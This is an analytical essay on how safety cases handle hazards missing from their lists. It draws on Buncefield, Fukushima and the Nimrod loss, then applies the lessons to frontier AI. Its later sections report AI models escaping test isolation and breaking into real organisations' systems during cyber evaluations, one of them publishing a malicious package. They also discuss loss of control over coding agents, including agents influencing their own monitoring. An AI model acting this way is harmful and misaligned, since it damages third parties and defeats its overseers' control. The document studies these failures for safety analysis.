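The explosion was also less unusual than it first seemed. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board at first shared the common view among industry and experts that nothing like it had happened before. It then learned of other explosions in large, unconfined clouds of petrol vapour, and listed seven somewhat similar incidents. Nobody appeared to have investigated them thoroughly. People had treated the lack of a well-known case as evidence that open petrol clouds do not explode violently, which is closed-world reasoning about the form of the harm.

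*Buncefield* records that fuel and firefighting liquid leaked out of the bund, the wall meant to contain spills, and reached the groundwater. A wall that would hold a cold spill has to withstand much harsher conditions during a fire.

### The wave at Fukushima

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, planned for a flood 3.1 metres above sea level, the height of a tsunami that had reached a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast produced a much larger tsunami. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, the operator's own survey, found that the water had reached about 14 to 15 metres and was 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings.

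Once the designers had chosen a flood height, they could protect the plant against any flood below it, whatever the cause. But the height they chose, 3.1 metres, was far too low, and even four times that would have been only 12.4 metres.

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant relied on historical records when they chose to plan for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. They had no records of tsunami floods at the site or of earthquakes just offshore, and according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, this lack of data supported their choice. They took the gap in the records as a sign that no larger wave would come from nearby. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake was credible there, although Chile and Alaska had both had earthquakes of about that size in the 1960s. Common practice in other countries was to take the strongest recorded earthquake in the region,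 increase its magnitude, and assume that it would strike at the point nearest the plant.

By 2011 the operator, TEPCO, had tried a newer model of the earthquake source and calculated a wave similar in size to the flood that later occurred. The company was still evaluating the matter and had taken no further protective measures. So by then people had identified the large wave as a hazard but underrated it.

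The plant also had defence in depth, with equipment for normal running, equipment for recovering from disturbances, and safety systems for accidents. The flood disabled equipment in all three layers at once.

With almost no electrical power, the operators could not cool three of the reactors, and the fuel melted. Heat and steam kept raising the pressure inside the containments, the last barrier. At Unit 2 the pressure passed the design limit late on 14 March, and the operators could not open the valves to relieve it. The containments of all three reactors eventually failed, partly because the flood had removed the power needed to cool and vent them.

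The same plant withstood the earthquake much better, because Japanese engineers had built in large margins against earthquakes but no comparable margin against floods. The shaking also went well beyond what the designers had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign that it had affected the main safety features.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The US response to Fukushima* (2016) blames overconfidence in predicting rare catastrophes and calls for additional layers of safety. Extra layers would help only if the same floodwater could not reach them or if they worked differently. An air-cooled generator at Unit 6 still worked after the flood, and operators later used it to restart the cooling for a water-cooled one. The IAEA likewise recommends making the layers more independent and more diverse.

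### Four conditions for covering unlisted causes

At Buncefield and Fukushima, the designers had left the cause of the spill or the flood open, as conservative coverage requires. But they had assumed what form the harm would take at Buncefield and how large it would be at Fukushima. To see what a bound needs, we can go back to the depot's wall and ask how an overflow could still harm somebody outside it. There may be more liquid than the wall can hold, the liquid or its vapour may go around the wall, or the event that causes the overflow may also break the wall. Ruling these out gives three conditions:

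1. A known quantity limits the harm, and the barrier can hold that quantity.
2. Every route to the harm crosses a known boundary, where the barrier stands.
3. The barrier works whatever the cause.

If all three hold perfectly, the harm stays inside and nobody needs a list of causes. In practice engineers can never be quite sure of the second and third, since any real barrier may have a small gap. This is why a fourth condition matters:

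4. Nothing in the system searches for gaps in the barrier.

Suppose a system's protections have a gap on one route in a thousand. An accident that takes a route at random will get through about once in a thousand times, but a thief who can try all thousand routes will get through. So would a saboteur, a worker looking for a quicker way to do the job or, potentially, an AI system. Leaking liquid also gets through every crack it touches, but it can't open the drain valve in the wall that holds it in, as an employee might to let out rainwater.

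| Protection | Known quantity | Known boundary | Works whatever the cause | Nothing searches for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless substitute for the toxic liquid | Yes, no toxic liquid is left | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |
| Wall around the depot's tank | Yes, if no large unknown source feeds the tank | Yes for liquid, no for vapour | Mostly, but a lorry could crash into both tank and wall | Yes, if nobody has a reason to defeat the wall |
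| Single-failure rule for aircraft | No, the limit of one failure is an assumption | No physical boundary | Only if the parts are truly independent | Assumed, since the FAA leaves out sabotage |
| Reactor containment | Known for the radioactive material, but not for the pressure | No, if coolant escapes through a connected system | No, if the accident also removes cooling and power | Yes, apart from sabotage |
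| Bund at Buncefield | Known for the petrol, but not for the force of the explosion | No, vapour spread beyond the wall | No, the bund leaked during the fire | Yes |
| Flood protection at Fukushima | No, the records were too short | Yes, the water came from the sea | No, one flood disabled three layers | Yes |

The single-failure rule has a better record than the table suggests. Airlines have relied on it for decades, and designers combine it with inspections, testing and calculated probabilities. But it protects against unlisted causes only when they affect one part, or several parts whose dependence the designers have allowed for. The brake rule comes closer to meeting the first condition because it limits the stopping distance itself.

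The first condition is easiest to meet when people decide how much of something is present. Staff at the depot can read the tank's size from the maker's plate, and a manager can refuse a larger one. Nobody controls how high the sea rises, so a maximum flood height is always an estimate, and it can be badly wrong if it is based on a short record.

Conservatism also costs money and reduces capacity, because the depot has to build the wall, give up the land inside it and keep that land drained, even if an overflow never happens.

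## How do safety cases argue that no hazard was left out?

Even if the tank is well protected, the depot's engineers have to persuade a regulator or an owner that the protection is enough. They do this in a safety case, where the reader sees only the hazards the engineers listed. The engineers therefore need to give some reason to believe they listed all the important ones.

### The usual argument

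Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose rules appear in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how the author splits a goal into smaller ones, and a solution refers to evidence. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, give a small example. Adapted to the depot, it looks like this:

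- Goal: The tank is acceptably safe to operate
  - Strategy: Argue over all hazards
    - Context: The hazard list
    - Assumption: "All hazards are completely and correctly identified"
    - Goal: The depot has controlled overfilling
      - Solution: Test results for the two shutoffs
    - Goal: The depot has controlled the mixing of reactive liquids
      - Solution: Records of checks at the gate

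The completeness claim, that there are no other hazards, is an assumption. Writing it on the diagram is better than leaving it unstated, but Goal Structuring Notation doesn't require support for an assumption. The safety case therefore gives evidence for its claims about overfilling and mixing but none for the completeness claim.

A template from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group includes the weaker assumption that all system hazards have been "correctly identified", without the word "completely". The template is stricter about causes and requires a separate argument that the ways software can contribute to each hazard have been completely and correctly identified.

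Other authors claim only that they have dealt with "all identified hazards". The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, who developed GSN, that authors can put such a claim on the diagram and refer the reader to the hazard log, even though the real argument about those hazards is much less simple. The wording also avoids the question of completeness, since the claim would be true even if the log were empty.

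Hawkins and colleagues want safety case writers to defend the hazard list in a second document, called a confidence argument. It has to give grounds for trusting the list, identify the remaining gaps in the writers' knowledge, and explain why those gaps are too small to matter. This shows reviewers where to find the completeness claim, but it also requires the list of gaps to be complete.

### What a good process can show

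Safety cases usually justify trust in a hazard list by describing how people made it. For example, the analysts were experienced, they used a recognised method such as HAZOP, and an independent reviewer approved the result. Hawkins and colleagues expect confidence arguments to consist largely of such "process" claims.

Facts about how a hazard list was made are useful for spotting a bad one. If nobody who drives the lorries or operates the tank helped make the list, a reviewer has reason to reject it even without finding a missing hazard.

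They are much less able to show that a list is complete. Suppose the tank has 20 important hazards, and a good team has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even with a 99% chance of finding each hazard, the team would miss at least one about 18% of the time. The team's quality is good evidence that it found most of the hazards, but the safety argument depends on it having found all the important ones.

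Further evidence helps only if it would probably look different if a hazard were missing. The following invented figures start from the 12% chance that the list is complete and apply Bayes' rule to three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability if the list is complete | Probability if it is incomplete | New chance that the list is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit of the paperwork finds no fault | 95% | 90% | 13% |
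| A second team with the same training finds no new hazard | 100% | 40% | 26% |
| A second team with a different method and access to the site finds no new hazard | 100% | 10% | 58% |

The audit adds almost nothing because the paperwork for an incomplete list usually looks as good as the paperwork for a complete one. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the British judge Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that audits of safety cases tend to examine the process instead of the substance. He also quoted a former railway inspector, who told an earlier inquiry that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case is adequate.

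### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to investigate, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

A duct carrying very hot air ran through a bay low in the fuselage, next to a fuel tank. Fuel most likely overflowed through a valve on another tank during refuelling, then reached the duct and ignited. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the duct and the valve were both operating as designed, so liquid escaped without any part failing, as it had at the depot.

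The aircraft had a safety case, and the process behind it looked respectable. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The three phases took about four years.

They had not overlooked the danger from the duct, which was on their list as Hazard H73. The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains what happened to the entry:

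1. BAE Systems left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified". In all, it left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the others the misleading impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
3. The ministry's team then graded the outstanding risks itself, and put H73 down as "Tolerable".
4. QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the company's reports.

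Clifford-Marsh of Army Technology reports that Baber, who led the ministry's team, later said the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

The Military Aviation Authority lists several false statements in the safety case that made the fire look less likely or less serious:

| Claim in the safety case | Reality |
|---|---|
| The bay had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
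| The duct was in use only when the engines were starting | It was routinely in use during flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some parts of the ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988 |

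The estimate for leaks is far too low, even if it is read generously as applying to each coupling separately. If each aircraft had 300 couplings, it would have a leak about once in 3,300 hours, and 30 leaks in a year would require 100,000 hours of flying. Eleven aircraft could not fly that many hours in a year even if they never landed.

The list also omitted the most likely cause. The valve was just in front of the bay, and earlier flights had shown that refuelling could force fuel out of it. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and get in again through the joints. The list did include the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but the people who graded that hazard underrated it.

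According to the review, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* calls the case "unfortunately typical". Engineers who assess safety only after most of the design is finished come under pressure not to find serious problems, because major changes are so expensive by then.

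Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. In this case, a mechanic could have corrected the leak rate, and a crew member could have explained when the duct was in use.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Another way to counter the assumption that a system is safe is eliminative argumentation, in which a safety case's authors write down every reason they can find to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and then try to eliminate each one. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a spill at another depot with the same tank. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For instance, if staff tested the trip with water, the test doesn't show that it works with lighter liquids.

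*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a scoring method proposed by Goodenough and colleagues. A score of x|y means that x of the y defeaters, or doubts, found so far have been resolved. Confidence should grow as more are found and resolved, but the method does not define by how much.

The score can also mislead. A depot that raises five doubts and answers them all gets 5|5, while one that raises 40 and answers 38 gets 38|40. The first score looks better, but the second depot has probably examined its tank more thoroughly. If neither depot has thought of the lighter liquid, the omission won't show in either score.

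Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby take a stricter approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want nearly every step of a safety case to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* notes that all existing notations build on inductive argument, in which true premises make the conclusion only probable.

The deductive approach has an advantage for hazard lists because the writers must state as a premise that the list is complete, and a reviewer can then ask for evidence.

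Bloomfield and Rushby also want a safety case to be indefeasible, which means that no further true information would overturn its conclusion. The depot's case is not indefeasible, since the density of the next delivery could overturn it, but its engineers can't know this if they have never thought about density. They can show only that they have answered every defeater they found. *Assurance 2.0* therefore goes too far when it says that a completed case, with its record of defeaters, establishes "soundness and indefeasibility". Indefeasibility is more useful as a goal for reviewers, because pursuing it means looking for anything that would change the decision.

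To weigh evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which compare how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One well-known measure, for evidence E and claim C, is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] ÷ [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)].

The score is 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and 1 for evidence that could occur only if the claim were true. The paperwork audit scores 0.03, and the two second teams score 0.43 and 0.82. Someone still has to estimate how often a second team would miss what the first team missed, and there is little data on this.

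*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these ideas to AI. If reviewers raise a defeater to explore a possible weakness and it survives investigation, they mark the affected claim as unsupported. Some doubts will remain even in a finished case, and the paper sorts them using categories from Bloomfield and Rushby. Each category could include a doubt about the depot's list:

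| Kind of doubt | What is uncertain | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the reasoning is logically coherent | The argument never states that the list is complete |
| Evidential | Whether the evidence is good enough | One morning's HAZOP is weak evidence of completeness |
| Interior | Whether a valid step is also sound in this setting | The argument relies on the sensors showing the true level, which they don't for lighter liquids |
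| Contextual | What happens outside the developer's control | A supplier may change a recipe |

People who write a safety case have to accept whatever doubts they can't resolve. For contextual doubts, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests continuing to check the safety case while the system is operating, which could reveal a doubt that nobody had raised.

### Unknown scenarios on the road

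Makers of self-driving cars can't list every situation that a car will meet, and two standards require them to deal with this openly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs because a design is inadequate for some situation, even though nothing has failed. Low sun might dazzle a working camera, for example. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
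|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles them safely | Engineers change the design or restrict where the car can drive |
| Unknown | Harmless surprises | Engineers search for them through simulation and driving tests |

The manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk from both hazardous groups is acceptable. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it in use for hazards that the tests missed.

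Testers can estimate how often a car will meet something new. Suppose the test cars have driven for T hours, and a particular kind of scenario occurs at a rate of λ per hour. The chance that nobody has seen it yet is e^(−λT), so all the unseen kinds together occur at an expected rate of

Σ λe^(−λT) per hour.

The expected number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once is Σ λTe^(−λT), which is T times as large. Therefore

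rate of new kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ T.

If the cars have driven 100,000 hours and met 20 kinds of difficult scenario exactly once each, testers should expect a new kind about every 5,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would meet about two new kinds a day.

The formula, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, gives some information about scenarios that nobody has listed. But it counts harmless and fatal surprises alike, and only if somebody notices them. The estimate can also become wrong when the cars move to a new city or receive new software.

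The other standard, UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a self-driving vehicle. It gives authors long lists of things they might have forgotten, and it requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The depot's comparison of the displayed level with the lorry's meter could serve as one. A mismatch during a partial fill would show, before anything spilled, that the engineers' claim about the sensors was false. This works only if warning signs appear before the harm. If the first light delivery also fills the tank, someone has to watch the comparison and stop the pump in time.

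Guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems devotes a stage to operation outside the conditions the designers planned for. Developers must show that the system can detect when it is leaving those conditions and has a strategy for minimising risk once outside them. These measures can protect against situations nobody listed, but not if the system classifies an unfamiliar situation as a familiar one.

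### The risk lists of AI companies

A general-purpose AI model has even fewer limits on where people use it. Leading developers deal with this by choosing a few kinds of severe harm and deciding in advance what to do if a model becomes capable of causing them. They publish these plans as safety frameworks and revise them from time to time. The table compares dated versions of three frameworks with the risks specified in the European Union's code for general-purpose AI:

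| Document | Main categories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems with extensive access; automated research and development |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI systems that undermine human control |
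| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

Biological and chemical weapons are in all four lists, but there is less agreement about manipulation. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, which the company removed in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, so the removal doesn't mean the company thought persuasion was harmless. But a reader who treated OpenAI's list as complete would get a different idea of what AI can do wrong than one who treated Google DeepMind's as complete.

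Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if, among other conditions, the risk is severe and the company can measure it. It needs measurements to know when a model has crossed a threshold, but requiring them excludes dangers that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list, of research categories, which includes models deliberately doing badly on tests and undermining safeguards. This is better than treating these dangers as absent, although OpenAI commits to less for them than for the tracked categories.

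The EU Code, which all three companies have signed, goes further by requiring companies to look for risks beyond the four it specifies. For each model the Code covers, a company must assess those four and also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must decide which of these are systemic, meaning roughly that they could cause large-scale harm. It must also consider what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents.

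This duty makes it harder to treat the four categories as the whole list. But a company can do the search and report that it found no other hazards, and regulators will then have to judge that result mainly by how the company searched.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that the safety practices emerging for advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. In the process the paper describes, people define a system's purpose and boundaries before they identify its risks. When a framework has fixed categories, much of the risk identification happens before the developer has built the model. Fixed categories make models easier to compare, but they could lead developers to miss a risk that arises only from one model's new abilities or uses.

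Ziosi and colleagues do not present their list of open problems as exhaustive. They say that an area where they found few problems may be too poorly understood for anyone to state its problems clearly. A short list of AI risks warrants the same caution.

### The completeness claim in an AI safety case

A template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), *Safety case template for frontier AI*, shows where an AI safety case can make its completeness claim. It is for arguing that a model lacks the abilities that would create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In outline, the argument runs:

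- The model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk
  - It does not do so under any of the identified risk models, which describe how people might use it to cause harm
    - It cannot do the proxy tasks, which stand in for the skills each risk model requires
      - It failed those tasks in the evaluations

The safety case makes its main completeness claim when it moves from the identified risk models to cyber risk as a whole. A developer might distinguish four kinds of attacker, five methods and five kinds of target, which makes 100 combinations, and test the six that seem most dangerous. It then has to argue that the other 94 are no worse, and that no important attacker, method or target is missing from its lists. Even covering all 100 combinations would not show that nothing important is missing from the lists.

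The lower steps involve smaller completeness claims. The proxy tasks have to include every skill that matters for a risk model. The evaluators must also have tried every important way of getting the AI model to use its abilities, because a model that fails a task with one set of tools may succeed with better ones.

Developers can rely less on the list of risk models by testing the model on tasks that any serious attack would require. A model that can't navigate a simple computer network, for example, probably can't carry out a complex intrusion, even of a kind that nobody has described. This is a form of conservative coverage, but the developer still has to defend the claim that every serious attack needs the tested skill. The claim could fail if, for instance, the model helps a human expert who already knows the network and needs only one piece of code.

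The argument also stops working once the model passes the tests. By early 2026, Ziosi and colleagues already counted sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities among the dangers of advanced AI. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse, so it needs to know the ways around them, which attackers will also be looking for.

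## Can an AI safety case cover hazards that are not on its list?

A developer who relies on safeguards needs to find the gaps in them before other people do. Testing the model will not reveal every gap, because some are in the company rather than the model, such as uncertainty about who may switch the model off. Researchers have therefore begun to apply STPA to AI companies. Their results are useful, but they acknowledge that the results are incomplete.

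### STPA on a company's coding agents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how a generic AI company could lose control of an AI agent that its engineers use to write code. Losing control means that people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The agent can change the company's own codebase and may work for hours at a time, while automated monitors and human reviewers check what it does. The researchers had no inside access, so they reconstructed these arrangements from laws and from documents published by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

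The researchers considered the older methods but did not use them. FMEA examines how each component fails, and they were more interested in how components interact. Fault trees require an identifiable event that starts the trouble, but a company may lose control of its AI gradually. HAZOP requires a clear design intent for each part of the process and does not account for anything in the process working against its controls. The researchers also rejected numerical estimates because there is no accepted way to break a loss of control into steps with known probabilities.

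The criticism of fault trees is a little harsh, since they can include unsafe commands as well as broken parts. The criticism of HAZOP is stronger. If the design intent is "write the code that the engineer asks for", almost anything the agent writes could fit it, so the guide words reveal few deviations.

The analysis starts from six losses: of intellectual property, of ethical or safety standards, of reputation, of revenue, of legal standing, and of human control over the company's codebase and infrastructure. Eight hazards could lead to them:

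1. The agent has more permissions than its task needs.
2. People put its output to use without an effective independent check.
3. Important monitoring data reach people only after automated filtering.
4. The safeguards do not match the model's real abilities or autonomy.
5. Somebody gives the agent a problem outside the range the company has validated.
6. The agent works faster than the company can detect a problem and step in.
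7. The model influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it.
8. The company cannot safely undo the agent's work or shut it down.

None of the six losses is an injury or death outside the company. Carlucci and colleagues leave those to an analysis of society as a whole, because they think mixing the two levels would make the results too vague to act on. This keeps the work manageable, but the analysis would count an agent's harm to strangers only as damage to the company, for example to its reputation.

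The three controllers in the control diagram are a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. Together they have seven control actions, and the researchers found 22 ways these could be unsafe. For example, the oversight team might stop the agent too late because the team's approval procedure is slow or an alert is waiting in a queue.

Even this short table has gaps. Its column for actions that come too early or too late lists the agent writing code after an engineer has told it to stop, but not the agent running commands after such an order. It also omits the oversight team replacing a harmful output too late. STPA's four types should prompt an analyst to consider both omissions.

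Carlucci and colleagues say they covered only a subset of the unsafe actions. They also used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, and a second copy of the model to group them into roughly 30 types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider, and they call the results candidates, not a complete list. An AI tool for hazard analysis can also introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool, and one of the hazards it identifies is that the tool emails a report with unresolved errors.

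The researchers admit that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which still depend on analysts' judgements but make them open to inspection. Comparing their list with a second team's would allow a capture-recapture estimate of how many hazards the researchers missed.

### What the public documents leave out

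The researchers also used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks a written plan for missing controllers, duties and feedback. AI companies don't publish such a plan as one document, so the researchers assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They found about 50 gaps, inconsistencies and controls that might be inadequate.

The published material is fairly detailed about enforcement, such as code review and limits on the commands an agent may run. It is much thinner on who is responsible for the rules. The plan has 21 control relationships, and in four of them nobody is named as the controller:

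- keeping the model's access rights up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and reporting on it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents name a senior officer who can allow internal use of a model before a full audit, but they name nobody with the power to withdraw it.

Carlucci and colleagues conclude from such a gap only that outsiders cannot tell who at a company can pause a model, not that nobody can. When they compare the plan with other evidence, they mark each requirement as met, violated or unknown. This is open-world reasoning, and a regulator can then ask the company about each unknown.

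A third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how controls that work as designed can weaken through ordinary use. The researchers worry mainly about drift, in which managers grant exceptions to the rules, engineers remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and the number of reviewers stays the same while the agent's output grows. A reviewer with six hours a day can spend 18 minutes on each of 20 changes, but less than four minutes on each of 100. Each decision may be reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster weakens several safeguards together, much as the lighter liquid defeated both of the depot's sensors. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately worked against its controls.

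Six months earlier, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues had taken a more general approach in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). For each point in a control loop, they listed the features of AI that could lead to a loss of control, so that engineers can use the list as prompts. Their example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

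The prompts fit a simple loop during normal operation but do not yet fully address groups of AI agents, AI that changes its own training, or controllers that are part human and part AI. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework would apply to artificial general intelligence. The list also cannot include a prompt for a feature of AI that nobody has noticed yet.

### Test exercises that reached real companies

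In 2026, Anthropic found that its safety testing had included an unlisted hazard. Before releasing a model, the company measures how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. An outside partner builds the network of a fictional company, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has to break in and find a hidden piece of information. To measure what the model can do, Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

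The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner knew. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In one, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

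The safety argument for the tests was roughly this:

1. A model can attack only the systems it can reach.
2. The only systems it can reach are the fictional ones.

Therefore it is safe to run the model without its usual safeguards.

Premise 2 was false, and the testers had accepted it without an adequate check. They had assumed domain closure, meaning that no systems existed beyond the ones they had set up. The model's reasoning sometimes contained a similar assumption. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified one target as a real company but took it to be part of the exercise, partly because the test network could reach it. The instructions had not said which systems were in scope.

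In July, Anthropic searched for incidents in 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed other runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

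A small sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the event.

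### Would a question about feedback have exposed the connection?

STPA asks what each controller needs to know and how it finds out. For these tests, part of the answer might have looked like this:

| Controller | Control action | What it needs to know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test team | Start a run without the usual safeguards | Whether the model can reach the internet | No check that revealed the open connection |
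| Test team | Stop a run | Whether the model has left the exercise | Mostly a sample of transcripts, afterwards |
| Claude | Attack a system | Whether the system belongs to the exercise | A false statement in the instructions, and whatever the model observes |

One unsafe control action is "the test team starts a run without the usual safeguards when the model can reach the internet". To explain how that could happen, analysts would ask how the team knows the network is sealed, without having to guess which setting somebody might get wrong.

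Anthropic's own remedies are similar. It concluded that checking every internet access path before the tests, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In August it asked its partners to do both, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false.

So STPA would probably have exposed the missing feedback if the test environment had been on the diagram. The analysis that Carlucci and colleagues published in June would have missed it, because they drew the system boundary around the company and none of their nine controlled processes is a test in a partner's environment. Similarly, Anthropic spent much of the spring tightening its security but later admitted that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

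A sealed network would have prevented the incidents, but a safety case would also have to cover how the models behaved once they were online. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed this behaviour. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. This figure is probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions. Anthropic could have measured this behaviour earlier if somebody had thought of the situation, and it says that other gaps in its tests are likely to remain.

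### Showing that a model lacks an ability

A developer can try to limit the harm in every situation instead of listing more situations. As with the depot's wall, this requires a known quantity that limits the harm, a known boundary that every route to harm crosses, a barrier that works whatever the cause, and nothing in the system that searches for gaps.

One strategy is to show that the model cannot do the harmful thing at all. If a model cannot attack a network, that holds for every user and motive, including unlisted ones.

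Tests can show that an AI system has an ability much more easily than they can rule one out. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that testers can always miss a serious problem. For example, experts examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles safely. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the car's makers would need about three million safe miles in the conditions that the car will meet later. A language model's conditions change whenever somebody gives it better tools, so its past record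 may not meet that requirement.

This strategy is no longer available for cyberattacks by the most capable models. In the 2026 incidents, Claude broke into real organisations using only basic techniques.

### Isolating the model

If a sealed network contains only fictional systems, an attack can damage only the simulation, whatever the model can do and whatever caused the attack.

Anthropic's incidents involved routes with no barrier across them, whereas OpenAI's models got through a barrier that had a previously unknown flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through this flaw and had then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Checking the configuration would not have revealed the flaw, because nobody knew about it. The models found it because they were looking for a way to complete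 their task.

Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model try to escape before they begin a test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This is a sensible use of the model's ability to search, because engineers can close any way out it finds. If it finds none, they know only that this search failed, and a later model might succeed.

Isolation also makes a model much less useful. The coding agent studied by Carlucci and colleagues has to change the company's real codebase, so its work must regularly leave any sealed environment, and somebody has to decide each time whether to allow this.

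### Proving safety against a model of the world

The most ambitious strategy is to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues gave this family of approaches the name "guaranteed safe AI" and described its three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, showing how far the system meets the specification in that world model.

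For conservative coverage, they want the mathematical world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", to overestimate the range of possibilities.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. At level 4, there is also a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

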